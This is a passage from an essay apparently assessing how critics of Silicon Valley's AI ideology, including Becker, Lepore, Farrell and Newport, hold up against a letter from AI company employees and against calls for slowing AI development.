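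The letter counts against Becker's claim to Hendrix in April 2025 that these ideas were very popular among technology executives but "a lot less popular" among the people who work for them, which gave him hope. He may still be right about the industry as a whole. There is roughly one signatory for every 800 technology workers in Daub's three counties, and some signatories presumably live elsewhere. But AI companies employ far fewer people, so 1,100 is a substantial number there. Becker was also talking about the entire ideology, and an engineer can fear losing control of a machine without wanting to live forever or move to Mars.

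The letter's implications for his claim about interests are less clear. Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, notes that leading figures in Silicon Valley have begun to call publicly for a slowdown. A slowdown would reduce their companies' sales, which counts against the idea that warnings are advertising. But it might also protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to see which rules the companies support once those rules start to cost them money.

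Other critics have mostly kept their earlier positions. The historian Jill Lepore, Hedges's guest, traces the outlook of Silicon Valley's leaders to the technocracy movement, science fiction and comic books, much as Becker does. Her agreement isn't fully independent, since Becker cited her when discussing Musk's misreading of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with Hendrix. In October 2026, Farrell reprinted his review of Becker in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, and told readers it was an older piece.

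The computer scientist Cal Newport replied to the Anthropic employees without discussing history. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* first argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the employees are worrying about a machine their companies can't build. Such a machine would be no safer because the idea once appeared in a New York magazine, should he turn out to be wrong.
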